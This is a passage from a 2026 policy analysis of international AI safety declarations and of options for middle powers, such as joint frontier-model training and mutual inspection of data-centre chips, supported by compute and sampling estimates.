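Both statements remained open to new signatures. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which noted France's absence in September, cautions that a country can decline to sign without opposing the principle. France's leading role in the Paris Call supports this. The United States and China signed neither statement at the start.

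Saudi Arabia's absence is more noticeable because it hosted a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Riyadh just before the September call. Its AI chief urged participants there to turn shared principles into action (Hassan, 2026, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*).

OpenAI, the planned main tenant of the Stargate UAE campus, signed the Paris Call, and the UAE, its host, signed the September call, so both have endorsed outside evaluation. Humain and xAI plan a site in Saudi Arabia. Neither company nor the Saudi government was among the first signatories of either call, although Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

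Even signatories have promised little that anyone could enforce. The Paris Call commits them to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the standards could vary with the data centre's location. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that companies promised shutdown mechanisms but that the declaration set no deadlines or common risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked means of enforcement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among urgent needs, but the Canadian text omits the word from the same sentence.

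António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants something broader. In September he called for global coordination because AI risks cross borders (Arab News, *UN chief calls for global coordination on AI risks*, 2026). On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He gave them no document to sign, and no champion state is known to have committed to his timetable. The UAE and Canada have come closest by endorsing the idea of an international institution.

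A global framework would need both leading powers, the United States and China, but at a Security Council meeting on 23 September they differed over how to regulate AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). They have made some progress on a smaller matter. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

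### Joint development and mutual inspection

Middle powers could also act together without waiting for Washington and Beijing. The most ambitious option is to build a frontier model jointly. The five European, South Korean and Indian blocks of chips compared earlier, including Mistral's near Paris, together have the speed of about 29,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. At 40% of top speed, they could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in

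10<sup>26</sup> / (29,000 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or 40 days, if they were all in one place. They are in five countries and have other users. They also equal only about 4% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025. A joint project would therefore need a new site, and the partners would have to agree on who hosts it, who holds the weights and who may switch it off.

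A less expensive version is what Stanford FSI calls a "third stack", a set of open-weight models and varied hardware that several countries adopt as an alternative to American and Chinese systems. The countries would agree on purchasing standards and use their combined spending to bargain with suppliers. Each country would be tempted to leave for a better private deal, and Stanford FSI thinks Washington might encourage this if it saw the project as a threat. The UAE's special treatment in July 2026 shows how attractive such a deal can be.

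Stanford FSI also considers a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. A champion state could accept reporting and inspections at its data centres in exchange for protection against another cut-off like the one in June. But many governments do not trust American assurances to last, and countries with nothing Washington wants would have little to bargain with. The Gulf states have electricity and capital to offer, so they could probably get better terms than most.

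Mutual inspection would need less trust because each government could check the others. Inspectors could start with a chip registry and compare serial numbers at random. If 1% of the chips at a site with 27,000 were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

Inspectors could then compare the site's power use and billing records with what the operator had declared, which would make it hard to move many chips or hide a long training run at a declared site. Finding an undeclared site would be harder, and inspectors would still need the developer's cooperation to learn what a model could do.

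Companies would worry about spies among the inspectors, and governments would worry about security. Iran has threatened the Abu Dhabi campus, so the UAE has reason to keep the site's layout and defences private. Inspectors could limit the danger by reporting only chip counts and total use.

Reciprocity would be the hardest part to agree on. G42 has accepted American monitoring without Emirati monitoring in return. A mutual arrangement would let Emirati inspectors into OpenAI's data centres in Texas, which Washington would probably refuse. France and Canada could try mutual monitoring with each other first, since both signed the Paris Call and each supports a developer that also signed it.
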